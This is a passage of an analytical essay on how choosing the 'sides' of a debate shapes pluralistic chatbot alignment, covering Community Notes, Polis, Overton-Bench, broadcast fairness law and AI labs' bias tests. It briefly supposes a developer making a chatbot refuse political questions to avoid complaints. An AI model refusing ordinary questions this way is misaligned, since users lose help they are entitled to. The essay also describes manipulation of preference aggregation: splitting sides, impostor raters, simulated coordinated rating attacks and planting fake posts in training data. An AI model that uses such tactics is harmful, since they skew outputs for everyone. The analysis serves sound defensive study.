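Liu and colleagues also tested the method on existing data in which 48 people rated how hazardous road videos looked. They trained image models on the ratings of three selected people per video. Choosing raters to push the scores up rather than down changed a model's average score for new videos by 7 points out of 100. In one test on the safety of chatbot responses, the share that a trained model flagged as unsafe rose from 16% to 72%, but in another it rose only from 0% to 5%.

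A company that chose which raters saw which of its answers could favour one answer while meeting every demographic quota. PARETO assigned responses to participants at random, which protects against this.

### Splitting a side in two

Some designers would rather average the sides' scores than use maximin. With A, B and C weighted equally, R1 averages 0.57 and R2 averages 0.53, so R1 wins. If a designer lists C as two sides of ten people with identical opinions, R1 falls to 0.475, R2 rises to 0.55, and R2 wins. A movement could try to get this advantage by emphasizing a minor disagreement between its factions.

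Adding an exact duplicate of a side doesn't change the result under maximin, but splitting a side whose members disagree can. When a designer divides a side, at least one part must rate an answer at or below the whole side's average. Further division can therefore lower an answer's lowest score or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Someone who wanted to defeat an answer could keep dividing the sides until one part strongly disliked it.

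### Faked support

Stray warned that an adversary might convince an AI that a position is much more widely held than it is, perhaps by planting material in its training data. If a developer asked a language model to list the significant positions on an issue, thousands of fake posts might be enough to get a tiny group's position onto the list. Under maximin, the group could then block answers as D did. A developer could prevent this by surveying real people to check each position's support, but this would be slow and expensive for a chatbot that takes questions on any topic.

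It may be easier to pretend to belong to a side already on the list. PARETO relied on people to state their own positions. When every side has equal weight, the smallest one takes the fewest impostors to sway. Suppose some supporters of R1 claim to belong to C, then rate R1 at 1 and R2 at 0. Eight impostors would produce a tie, and nine would make R1 win by 0.45 to 0.41. If the same nine people had openly joined A and given the same ratings, R2 would still have won.

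Ovadya and Thorburn expected adversaries to use fake or manipulated accounts against systems that reward cross-group approval. Truong, Wu and colleagues simulated such attacks in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025). Community Notes lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts. X infers the opposing sides from users' ratings and publishes a note only if people on different sides find it helpful.

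The researchers ran X's public code on simulated ratings from 10,750 users, some of whom deliberately marked down helpful notes of one political slant. When about 20% of users did this, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted, while other notes were hardly affected. With some combinations of polarisation and bias among the honest users, 5% of users were enough to suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

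X discards users whose ratings often conflict with the final verdicts, but this works only while attackers are rare. In simulations where attackers gave low ratings to helpful notes of every slant, the filter failed once attackers made up about 12% of users, because by then their ratings had changed the verdicts.

An attack on one slant might be visible. In simulations with a single political dimension, the share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20% to 1%, though the figures may differ on the real platform. A developer could watch for a similar collapse in one side's approval. A survey company that checks identities should also be harder to flood than an open website, but an attacker would need far fewer people to take over a side of 50 survey participants than to influence a site with a million users.

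### The Israeli and Palestinian dialogue

A list of sides can favour a particular result even when everyone involved is trying to be fair. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe looking for statements that both Israelis and Palestinians could support during the war in Gaza. They did this from April to July 2024 with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society peacebuilders.

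The organisers thought having only an Israeli side and a Palestinian side might marginalise Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either. They therefore used three sides: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each group first held its own online dialogue, partly to identify words and actions it would not accept from the others. About 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue. A language model condensed the most widely supported comments into short statements, Israeli and Palestinian reviewers checked them, and the participants voted on them.

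At least 84% of every side agreed with each of the ten published statements. The statement with the lowest figure demanded an end to the occupation and to the expansion of settlements. At least 92% of every side agreed with a call for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages.

These figures are remarkable, but all the participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to join. It seems very unlikely that 84% of all Israeli Jews would have supported the statement on the occupation. Konya and colleagues say clearly that the results don't represent the wider populations. Choosing people who were willing to talk made sense for a peace project that needed them to work together. But if a chatbot developer used the same people to represent "the Israeli side" and "the Palestinian side", the selection would have removed most of the disagreement before anyone rated an answer.

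One proposal is to recruit a varied group for the dialogue, then hold the final vote among a representative sample reached by telephone or in person. That would cost much more, and no nationally representative online panel exists for the West Bank and Gaza.

Using three sides also affected the weights. One score the organisers used to compare statements averaged the sides equally, so the two Palestinian groups had two thirds of the influence on it. They would have had half if all the Palestinians had formed one side. Nothing suggests that the organisers added the third side for this reason, and the agreement figures above don't depend on the weights, since they are the level of agreement on the least supportive side.

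The organisers also ran into the blocking problem. They initially screened comments by their lowest agreement across demographic groups. With many groups, such as those defined by age, gender or religiosity, one low score can eliminate a comment that bridges the main divide, and that score might be wrong because software had predicted many of the votes. To reduce this risk, they also admitted comments that did well under X's method. They warn that people agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on concrete ones, which makes it harder to find common ground that could support a peace agreement.

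### Fixing the sides in advance

The designer can guard against this by choosing the sides and publishing them before anyone rates the answers. The designer then can't try all four lists for A, B and C and keep one that R1 wins. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what they exclude, who decides on the exclusions, and whether the rule suppresses some populations more than others. With that information, members of C could at least ask why they weren't on the list.

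Publishing the list first doesn't stop a designer who can predict the ratings. Liu and colleagues chose their raters before using any ratings of the new videos, but they could still tilt the results, and more so when they had more of each person's past ratings. The gap between models pushed up and models pushed down was 2.3 points with 16 past ratings per person and 7.0 points with 288. PARETO's data are public, so a designer could often guess in advance which wording or threshold would favour a particular answer.

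Taking some of the choices away from the designer therefore helps. When Liu and colleagues used a public rule that ignored people's opinions to fix half of the assignments, the gap fell from 7.0 points to 2.8, with no loss of ratings. They also tried making each person rate a set number of items of each type, which helped with the videos but not clearly with the chatbot responses.

The equivalent for a list of sides would be a standing rule, such as always using the survey question that pollsters ask most often and always setting the threshold at 10%. But the most common question may reflect an old version of the debate, and a new position might not count until the next review. Impostors could also use a published list to see which side is the smallest.

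### Reporting several divisions

A developer could also publish the scores under several lists of sides. For A, B and C, readers would learn that R1 wins under three of the four lists and that the result depends on how the designer treats C.

Whether a method looks fair can depend on how people are divided into groups. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained four language models to answer as members of 13 demographic groups would, then measured how much better the models matched each group's most common survey answers. By gender, the models improved about three times as much for women as for men. By party, they improved more for Democrats than for Republicans. By education or income, the gaps between groups did not clearly widen, so someone could have made the method look fair by reporting only those two divisions.

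Extra divisions require more ratings, and a dishonest developer can still leave out the embarrassing divisions. The chatbot also has to give one answer. The developer could choose the answer whose lowest score across all the lists is highest, which would be R2 if the lists contained only A, B and C. But if any list included D as a side, R3 would win. Using several divisions is therefore more useful for exposing a questionable result than for choosing an answer.

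### Auditing many subgroups

Computer scientists met a similar problem in the 2010s, when they began testing whether software that makes decisions about people is fair. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagined a program that accepts all black men and white women and rejects all black women and white men. If the four groups are equally large, the program accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so it looks fair when race and sex are checked separately.

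Average approval scores can hide the same pattern. An answer about gun control might average 0.6 with supporters, opponents, city residents and rural residents, while scoring 0.9 with urban supporters and rural opponents but only 0.3 with rural supporters and urban opponents. Dividing people only by opinion or only by location would not reveal the low scores.

Kearns and colleagues proposed checking a very large number of subgroups at once. They proved that no efficient method is likely to find every violation in the worst case, but ordinary machine-learning techniques worked well on real data. Their training method is a game in which one algorithm looks for the subgroup that a program treats worst and another adjusts the program in response. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), experiments in 2019 confirmed that standard fairness methods often passed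 tests on single attributes such as race or sex but treated combinations of them very unequally.

The subgroups need some limit. Kearns and colleagues point out that one can accuse any imperfect program of being unfair to exactly the people it got wrong. Likewise, one can make any answer that some people disliked look unpopular by counting those people as a subgroup. An auditor should therefore define the subgroups by characteristics such as age, religion or region before looking at the ratings.

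Such an audit would also need far more people than PARETO had. PARETO collected about 186 ratings for each kind of response on each issue, or roughly 93 per side. Three yes-or-no characteristics would divide each side into eight subgroups of about 12 people. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, a subgroup's average would have a margin of error of about 0.17, larger than the gap between GPT's scores with liberals and conservatives.

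Turning every dissatisfied subgroup into a side would be a mistake, because with enough small sides, some group would block almost any answer. A low score from a subgroup is better treated as a reason to read the answer and ask the subgroup's members what is wrong with it.

### Rules that ignore the boundaries

A more radical defence is to use a rule that gives the same result however the designer draws the sides. Mori proves that this is impossible for a large class of rules. In his model, a rule combines people's rankings of the options within each district, then combines the districts' rankings, weighted by population. With at least four options, the result must sometimes depend on the boundaries if the rule treats all people alike, treats all options alike, and ranks one option above another whenever everyone does.

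The proof assumes that nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences. But approval scores can be compared if one person's 0.7 means roughly the same as another's. Averaging over the whole population then gives R1 a score of 0.64 and R2 0.52, however the designer merges or splits A, B and C. Averaging doesn't protect a group that the designer leaves out of the population, and the designer could still choose whom to recruit.

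But averaging can neglect a small group, and *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) shows that this can happen even when every group's minimum needs could be met. In the example, averaging always selects R1, which C rates at 0.2, although every group rates R2 at 0.5 or higher.

Population averages may be more useful as a check on maximin. When D blocks the other answers, maximin selects R3, which has a population average of 0.30, although R1 averages 0.61 and R2 averages 0.50. A developer who sees a gap that large should find out which side caused it, how many real people that side contains, and why it is on the list.

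## Whether an algorithm can find the sides

Some systems infer the sides from how people rate or vote, using the same procedure on every topic, because a designer who doesn't write the list of sides has fewer chances to rig it. If such a procedure required no human choices, it would also help a chatbot with questions whose positions nobody has listed yet.

Community Notes, Polis and a benchmark called Overton-Bench each use a version of this approach. Community Notes places people along a line, while Polis sorts them into groups. Overton-Bench sorts people in much the same way as Polis, then measures how many of the groups feel represented in an AI's answer.

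### Community Notes

Twitter, now X, began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm that Twitter used at the time. Users rated each other's notes as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0). The algorithm predicts the rating that user u would give to note n:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general tendency of users to rate notes as helpful.
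- iᵤ is how lenient this user is.
- iₙ is how helpful the note is, apart from any viewpoint it shares with its raters.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a line. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

Nobody tells the algorithm who is liberal or conservative. It works out all these values from the ratings, by making the following total as small as possible across all of them:

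(rᵤₙ − r̂ᵤₙ)² + 0.15(iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03(fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The first term is the error in predicting a rating. The other two are penalties for large values, and the penalty on μ, iᵤ and iₙ is five times the penalty on the positions. If a note is popular with people at one end of the line, explaining its ratings by the viewpoint they share therefore adds a smaller penalty than giving the note a high iₙ. A note gets a high iₙ only if people at different points on the line find it helpful. Twitter showed a note to the public if its iₙ was at least 0.40.

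In the invented example below, μ is 0.2 and the users are neither lenient nor strict. Each note has ten raters, nine at +1 on the line and one at −1.

| Note | iₙ | fₙ | Predicted rating at +1 | Predicted rating at −1 | Average of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Q | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

P has the higher average because most of its raters share its viewpoint. But only Q passes the threshold of 0.40, so Twitter would show Q.

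The formula has no list of sides and no boundary between them. Wojcik and colleagues see this as an advantage over sorting people into groups, which requires extra assumptions.

The algorithm was tested by asking Twitter users outside the programme what they thought of the notes. Its choices did about three percentage points better with Democrats and ten points better with Republicans than notes chosen by simpler rules, such as an earlier one that selected notes at least 84% of raters found helpful. In a later survey, nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful. At least 70% of each party either found them helpful or were neutral, which suggests that few people strongly objected. Still, a gap of about 30 points between the parties is large for notes chosen for their appeal across viewpoints.

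One possible reason is that the raters were not typical of Twitter's users. The pilot admitted only people in the United States who had a verified phone number and had not broken Twitter's rules in the past year. Raters chose which notes to rate, and Wojcik and colleagues cite research finding that they tended to pick content from the opposing political side.

Twitter then ran the algorithm once to get provisional verdicts, and also removed anyone whose early ratings matched those verdicts less than 66% of the time. This filter and a rule about the quality of people's own notes together removed roughly half of the raters. The filter can't distinguish a troll from a sincere member of a small group with unusual views, so either would lose all influence on the final result by disagreeing with 40% of the provisional verdicts.

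### Whether one line is enough

Wojcik and colleagues also tried giving each user and note a position on a second line. This reduced the typical error on ratings the algorithm had not seen from 0.076 to 0.073, about 4%. They kept a single line because they had little data and found one line easier to interpret, but they expected to add more lines as the number of contributors grew.

The PARETO study provides separate evidence on how well one line describes American opinion. Stray and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the line along which people's answers vary most, then a second line at right angles to it along which the remaining variation is greatest, and so on. The first line ran from liberal to conservative, as expected. But several issues fitted it poorly, and two of them, labour unions and the death penalty, were nearly at right angles to it, so knowing how liberal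 people are would reveal little about their views on either. Many participants also gave liberal answers on some issues and conservative answers on others.

The estimates for particular issues are rough. Each participant answered questions on only four of the 20 issues, so on average about 235 people answered both questions in a pair, which gives each correlation a margin of error of about 0.13. The first line also depends on which issues the researchers chose, and a survey with more questions about crime or work might have produced a different one.

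The analysis shows that the two sides on labour unions and the death penalty are not the liberals and the conservatives, though it doesn't show that either issue has more than two sides. PARETO avoided this mismatch by asking people for their position on each issue, but an algorithm that uses the same line for every topic can't.

Suppose 100 people rate a note about the death penalty, 50 from each end of the liberal-conservative line. At each end, 40 support the death penalty and 10 oppose it. If 90% of supporters and 10% of opponents find the note helpful, then 74% of the raters at each end find it helpful. The algorithm would treat this as agreement between opposing viewpoints, although 18 of the 20 opponents of the death penalty rejected the note.

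A second line could reveal the disagreement if enough notes concerned the death penalty. If only a few did, the second line would hardly improve the average prediction, but it could change the verdict on most of those few notes. The small improvement in the Birdwatch pilot is therefore weak evidence that one line is enough for every topic. The pilot also ran only in a country with two main parties. A single line might do worse where language, religion or region divides people who agree about taxes.

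### Polis

Polis is an open-source tool for consulting large groups. Organisers have used it, for example, to consult the Taiwanese public on digital policy, as Ovadya and Thorburn describe. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's. Polis then groups people who vote alike and shows how much support each statement has in each group.

Polis forms the groups with a version of k-means clustering, a standard method that starts with k points in the space of opinions. The method assigns each person to the nearest point, moves each point to the average position of the people assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Unlike proportional clustering, k-means doesn't guarantee that a large enough group gets a point near it.

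A silhouette score usually determines the number of groups, k. For each person, a is the average distance to others in the same group and b is the average distance to people in the nearest other group. The person's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. Someone whose average distance is 2 within their group and 5 to the nearest other group scores 0.6. The computer tries several values of k and keeps the one with the highest average score.

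Polis then scores each statement by multiplying its support across the groups:

score = (A₁ + 1)/(N₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(N₂ + 2) × …

Here N₁ is the number of people in the first group who voted on the statement, and A₁ is how many of them agreed. The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from counting as near-certain support. For example, if only one person in the group has voted, and that person agreed, the group's support counts as 2/3 instead of 1. A statement needs some support in every group to score well, because one low number reduces the whole product.

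The number of groups can change which statement wins. In the invented example below, with 100 voters, the algorithm might treat the first two columns as one group or as two.

| Statement | Agree in group 1a (40 people) | Agree in group 1b (20 people) | Agree in group 2 (40 people) | Score with 1a and 1b together | Score with three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 36 | 6 | 32 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
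| N | 26 | 13 | 30 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

M wins when there are two groups and N wins when there are three. If the average silhouette were 0.31 for two groups and 0.30 for three, the computer would choose two, although the data support three almost as well. The silhouette also measures only how well separated the groups are, not whether the 20 people in group 1b have a distinct position that deserves a hearing.

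The choice of statements affects the groups at least as much as k does. Suppose people vote on ten statements about a carbon tax, and one participant thinks climate change is urgent but opposes all new taxes. If eight statements are about the urgency of climate change and two are about taxes, she agrees with the tax's supporters on eight of the ten, and Polis will probably put her in their group. If eight are about taxes and two are about urgency, Polis will probably group her with the opponents, even though her opinions are the same.

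Participants write most of the statements, which limits the organisers' control, but organisers can add statements at the start and remove others later. The most active participants may write far more than everyone else. Organisers also decide whom to invite, and a consultation advertised mainly to environmental groups could produce three clusters of environmentalists and none of their opponents.

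### Overton-Bench

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used Polis's approach to clustering to test AI models. Each of 1,208 participants in the United States received three of 60 questions, on topics such as gun control, religion and family. For each question, participants wrote their own view, voted on at least ten statements by other people, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented their perspective.

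The researchers grouped participants by their votes and treated each group as a viewpoint. If W(x) is the set of viewpoints on question x, and M(x) is the model's answer, then:

coverage = (number of viewpoints in W(x) that M(x) represents) / (number of viewpoints in W(x))

A model's OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints its answers represent, averaged across the questions. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that represented only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would cover two of the six and score 0.33. The researchers also calculated a version that weights each viewpoint by its share of participants, under which the same answer would score 0.66. An algorithm can compute either version, but someone has to decide which one a developer should aim for.

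The models' unweighted average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it would raise the score to only 0.69. Newer models may do better.

The clustering found many more sides than PARETO's two. A model that represented exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.169, which implies about six viewpoints per question. Since about 60 people answered each question, some groups must have been tiny. On gun control, the mixed position held by 5% of participants would be about three people.

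With groups that small, the cutoff matters a lot. The formal definition counts a viewpoint as covered if most people who hold it feel represented, but in practice the researchers required an average rating of at least 4. If three people gave ratings of 5, 5 and 1, two of the three would feel fully represented, but the average would be 3.67 and the viewpoint would not count. The models' ranking stayed stable when the researchers changed the cutoff, which is reassuring for comparing models but less so for making a decision about a particular small group.

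Overton-Bench also rewards something different from cross-group approval. Stray and colleagues point out that adding a viewpoint to an answer always improves its OvertonScore but can lower approval. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven models' coverage with their perceived political slant in an earlier study, and found that models with better coverage tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). With only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

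### Letting AI replace the participants

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them. They gave it what a participant had written and that participant's ratings of other answers to the same question. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly better than the 0.70 error from using the participant's average rating of the other seven answers.

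The researchers then replaced the human ratings with Gemini's predictions for one model at a time. The resulting rankings stayed close to the human ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, partly because the other seven models kept their human scores. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the political questions rose from 0.23 to 0.33, which moved it from seventh place to second. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend automated scoring as a first check, not as a substitute for people.

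AI can also supply the viewpoints themselves. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to present several perspectives on a situation. To build their reference list, they took machine-written perspectives that people had reviewed, removed near-duplicates, and had a language model add more until every situation had at least five. The trained models covered more of the listed perspectives than a much larger model did. But the researchers chose the minimum of five, so the list would include at least that many perspectives even for a situation on which people held only two views.

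A developer could also skip the list and ask a model the same question many times, hoping the answers cover the range of opinion. Sorensen and colleagues mention this as a possible way to simulate the Overton window. It would take little enough work to use on any topic, but it works only if the model includes the less prominent positions.

### Chatbots and the Dutch election

A Dutch test gives some idea of what chatbots do when nobody supplies a list of sides. Shortly before the general election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat which party various voters should choose. According to *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025), the authority gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament. Fifteen parties had won seats at the previous election.

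The authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported in *AP warns* (2025) that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases. One chatbot did so in over 80%. *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025), from Dutch News, reports that the far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) came first in about 30% of cases and the alliance of the Greens and Labour in about 25%. Each of 15 parties had an equal number of profiles, so perfect matching would have put one of those two first in about 13% of cases.

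The chatbots seldom recommended other parties. De León, Votta and colleagues, summarising the authority's findings, say the chatbots rarely recommended the liberal party D66 and almost never recommended the Christian Democrats, even to voters whose views matched that party's perfectly. D66 later won the most votes in the election.

Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that one party on the left and one on the right had each absorbed the votes in its part of the spectrum. He suggested that a model may pick a prominent party as a safe choice and fail to distinguish parties with similar views. Prominence can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, though it is a young right-wing party with less media coverage.

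The authority tested the chatbots' voting advice, not whether they described the parties fairly. When a voter asks for one party, the chatbot has to choose one, and a chatbot that always chose the PVV for right-wing voters might still describe every right-wing party fairly if asked. Fifteen parties may also form fewer than fifteen sides. On whether to build nuclear power stations, for instance, they might hold only two or three positions, and an answer with two sides could be adequate.

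Even so, the chatbots apparently had trouble telling similar parties apart when given a detailed profile. A developer who asked a model to list the sides on a Dutch issue could reasonably worry that it would describe one position on the left and one on the right and miss the centre. The authority's *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) described chatbots as a risk to the information people receive at election time.

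In a country with many parties, the parties can serve as the list of sides. For Germany's election in February 2025, Michel Schimpf and his team built a chatbot called Wahl.Chat that answered questions from party manifestos and told users when a party had not addressed a point. Working from manifestos prevents the model from omitting a party as unimportant, as long as the developers include that party's manifesto. But manifestos don't show disagreements within a party, and a list of parties leaves out people whom no party represents.

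### Choices hidden in the settings

Algorithms remove some discretion. The designers of Community Notes and Polis don't name the sides on each issue or assign people to them. They can't easily draw one division for abortion and another for gun control, because the same settings apply to every topic. When the code and data are public, outsiders can also check the calculation by rerunning it.

The remaining choices have a large effect on the result:

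| Choice | Community Notes in 2022 | Polis | Overton-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | US Twitter users who volunteered and passed the filters | People whom the organisers reach and who decide to join | A paid sample that matched the US population on age, sex, ethnicity and party |
| What they judge | Notes they come across and choose to rate | Statements by participants and organisers | Statements by other participants, plus ten from a pilot study for the first arrivals |
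| How opinion is divided | One line | Groups chosen by silhouette score | Groups chosen by silhouette score |
| What counts as success | iₙ of at least 0.40 | A high product of support across groups | An average rating of at least 4 out of 5 |

These choices are easy to overlook because they look technical. People would notice if a written list of sides left out opponents of the death penalty. An algorithm that places people on a single line could have the same effect, and the opponents might never find out, because there would be no list to check. A group on a written list can object that its view is described wrongly or that another group is missing, but a position of −0.3 on an unnamed line gives people very little to object to.

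No clustering method can settle whether an extremist group's approval should count, or whether every group should have equal weight.

It is also unclear how well these methods work in different countries. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, which covers work up to October 2026, found four studies that met its criteria for testing whether models cover the range of opinion in a whole population. It found none that made the comparison by country or subgroup.

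Clustering therefore seems most useful for drafting a list of sides. It can reveal a group the designer hadn't thought of, or show that a familiar division such as left and right fits an issue badly. The designer should run it with several values of k and several sets of statements, describe each group by the statements that set it apart, and ask its members whether they recognise the description. If a group appears under nearly every setting, there is good reason to list it. If it appears under only one, the designer needs some other reason to include it or leave it out.

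## Who decides which sides count

Someone has to judge whether the designer's reason is good enough. Broadcasters and election bodies faced similar choices long before chatbots, and people they left out sometimes sued them.

### The Fairness Doctrine

From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required radio and television stations to follow the Fairness Doctrine. In a 1985 report, the FCC wrote that stations had to cover controversial issues that mattered to the local community and give contrasting viewpoints a reasonable opportunity to be heard. In *Red Lion* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court described the doctrine as a duty to give "each side" of a public issue fair coverage. Neither description includes a way to identify the sides. Stations chose them, and the FCC intervened if it thought a choice was unreasonable.

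The FCC did settle one case in advance, which concerned who should answer a station's programme about Communist infiltration of American life. In guidance published in 1964, the FCC said it did not intend to make stations give time to Communists or their views. But it expected stations to reflect the disagreements among non-Communists about how to fight communism.

A government agency required balance among opponents of Communism but excluded Communism itself by name. The exclusion applied equally to Communists who wanted a violent revolution and those who wanted to win elections and nationalise the railways. It also meant that Communists, who were best placed to notice when a programme misdescribed their beliefs, had no claim to reply.

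Other challengers had mixed results. In *Red Lion*, a station broadcast a personal attack on a journalist, Fred Cook. The FCC ordered the station to give him time to reply whether or not he paid, and the Supreme Court upheld the order. In another case, a group of business executives who opposed the Vietnam War complained that a station had refused to sell them airtime and had covered antiwar views inadequately. The FCC rejected the complaint about coverage, and the Court held that stations didn't have to sell time to such groups (U.S. Supreme Court, 1973). It is much easier to prove that a programme attacked a particular person than that it gave a viewpoint too little attention.

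The doctrine may also have reduced debate. *AI's Political Architecture* says many people believe it led broadcasters to avoid controversial topics. A developer who feared complaints from omitted groups could similarly make a chatbot refuse political questions.

### A candidate in Arkansas

In 1992 the Arkansas Educational Television Commission, a state agency, planned debates between candidates for Congress. Each debate had about 53 minutes for questions and answers, so the staff decided to invite the major-party candidates and anyone else with "strong popular support". Ralph Forbes had collected the 2,000 signatures he needed to run as an independent, but the commission turned him down. He was a former member of the American Nazi Party, according to the press freedom group RCFP's *Unpopular candidate can be excluded from public television debate*, and he suspected that he was excluded because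 of his opinions.

A jury found that Forbes had not been excluded from the debate because of his views. An appeals court still ruled for him, reasoning that every candidate on the ballot had a presumptive right to take part. In 1998 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. It held that a state broadcaster may not exclude a candidate because of his views but may exclude him because few voters are interested in his candidacy. Including everyone could make debates unworkable, since six to eleven candidates commonly qualified for a single seat in Congress. After the appeals court's ruling, a public network in Nebraska had cancelled a Senate debate.

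The Court therefore accepted choosing participants by how much public support they have, but ruled out excluding them for extreme views, at least when the state runs the debate. By its reasoning, the network could not have excluded a popular neo-Nazi for being a neo-Nazi.

Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, agreed that the network didn't have to invite everyone, but objected that the staff had no written criteria and could have justified either inviting Forbes or excluding him. Two years before the 1992 election, Forbes had won 46.88% of the statewide vote in a Republican primary for lieutenant governor, with majorities in 15 of the district's 16 counties. The Republican won the district in 1992 by only three percentage points, so Forbes could have changed the result by taking a few votes. In another district, the staff invited a Republican who had raised less money than Forbes and went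 on to lose heavily.

Stevens wanted state broadcasters to set objective criteria before they knew who would apply, as federal election rules already encouraged private networks to do. This seems right, and it also applies to Stray's proposal that a chatbot should cover "significant" positions, because "significant" is as open to interpretation as "strong popular support". A threshold of 10% in a named survey might measure importance less well, but a group that fell short could at least check the figure.

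### The Wahl-O-Mat

Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) runs a website called the Wahl-O-Mat. Users agree or disagree with a list of political statements and see how closely their answers match each party's. At first the site covered only parties in parliament or polling above 3%, according to bpb's *Die Geschichte des Wahl-O-Mat*. In 2009 it opened to every party on the ballot. bpb's *Stimme zu. Neutral. Stimme nicht zu* (2019) announced that all 41 parties had supplied answers for the 2019 European election.

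But users could compare themselves with at most eight parties at a time, and they had to pick the eight before they saw any results. Volt Deutschland, a small pro-European party, sued. Six days before the election, an administrative court in Cologne ruled that the limit violated the parties' constitutional right to equal opportunity. According to Bäcker (2020), *Parteienrecht im Spiegel der Rechtsprechung*, the court reasoned that the limit put little-known parties at a disadvantage in practice, and that letting users go back and pick another eight did not fix this. The same court had accepted the limit in 2011 and now expressly changed its position.

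Stefan Marschall, a political scientist whose team helps develop the site, thought the ruling was mistaken. In Ddorf-Aktuell's *HHU-Professor bedauert Abschaltung des Wahl-O-Mat*, he points out that the site included every party, preselected none and left users completely free to choose. I think the court has the better argument, because a voter who has never heard of Volt won't select it, even if it would have been their closest match.

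DW reported that the bpb switched the site off after the ruling. The bpb had argued that a change was technically impossible at short notice, but the court did not find this credible. A month later, the agency explained in its reply to a freedom of information request, *Auskunft nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)* (2019), that by "technical" it had meant the site's educational design, not its software. The proceedings had cost about €4,800 by the time they ended in a court settlement, and the agency then committed itself to the change. Since that summer, users have been able to compare themselves with all the parties at once.

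Volt was already on the list when it sued, so being listed isn't always enough. A chatbot that can describe a dozen positions on an issue could still mention only the two that most users have heard of. The remedy is harder for a chatbot, though, because a reader can scan 41 percentages in a few seconds but won't read 41 paragraphs.

### Who draws the list for AI now

In AI, companies mostly choose the list of sides themselves, often without calling it a list. Anthropic's November 2025 evaluation used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with one prompt in each pair leaning left and the other right. An AI model graded whether the two answers were equally good. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* reports that two Claude models scored 95%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

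Pairing prompts this way gives every topic two sides. Tariffs divide both American parties, so a chatbot could answer a left-leaning and a right-leaning protectionist equally well without ever mentioning free trade, and its score would not show the omission.

Even when the sides are fixed, graders can disagree about what equal treatment means. In an appendix, *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes how Anthropic regraded a sample of 250 prompts with GPT-5. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one merely said the issue was complex, or when one side got a clearly more persuasive case, whereas Claude marked such pairs down.

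OpenAI's own evaluation, published in October 2025, used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic worded in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI instead asked the model to describe significant views fairly and to give each one attention according to its support and the evidence for it. This combines a headcount with something like Wikipedia's due-weight rule. In October 2026, as OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it retired much of the detailed style guidance and reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. These values are too broad to determine whether a model should treat abortion as having two sides or four.

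The White House order of July 2025 requires AI models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of a dogma they should not favour. Axios observes that the order defines bias in a way that favours the government's own position on contested issues. Like the FCC's guidance on Communists, the order singles out one position without listing the others.

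| Text | Sides it names | Countries with other divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluation (November 2025) | Left and right | Centres on US politics |
| OpenAI's evaluation (October 2025) | Liberal and conservative, in mild and strong wordings, plus a neutral wording | Began with US English |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | None | No separate list for any country |
| White House order (July 2025) | None, but it names DEI as a dogma to avoid | Covers only purchases by US agencies |

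OpenAI said early results suggested that the same kinds of bias, such as covering one view more fully than another, appeared in other regions. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that other regions have the same sides. For example, a test built on left and right would probably have missed chatbots' trouble telling similar Dutch parties apart.

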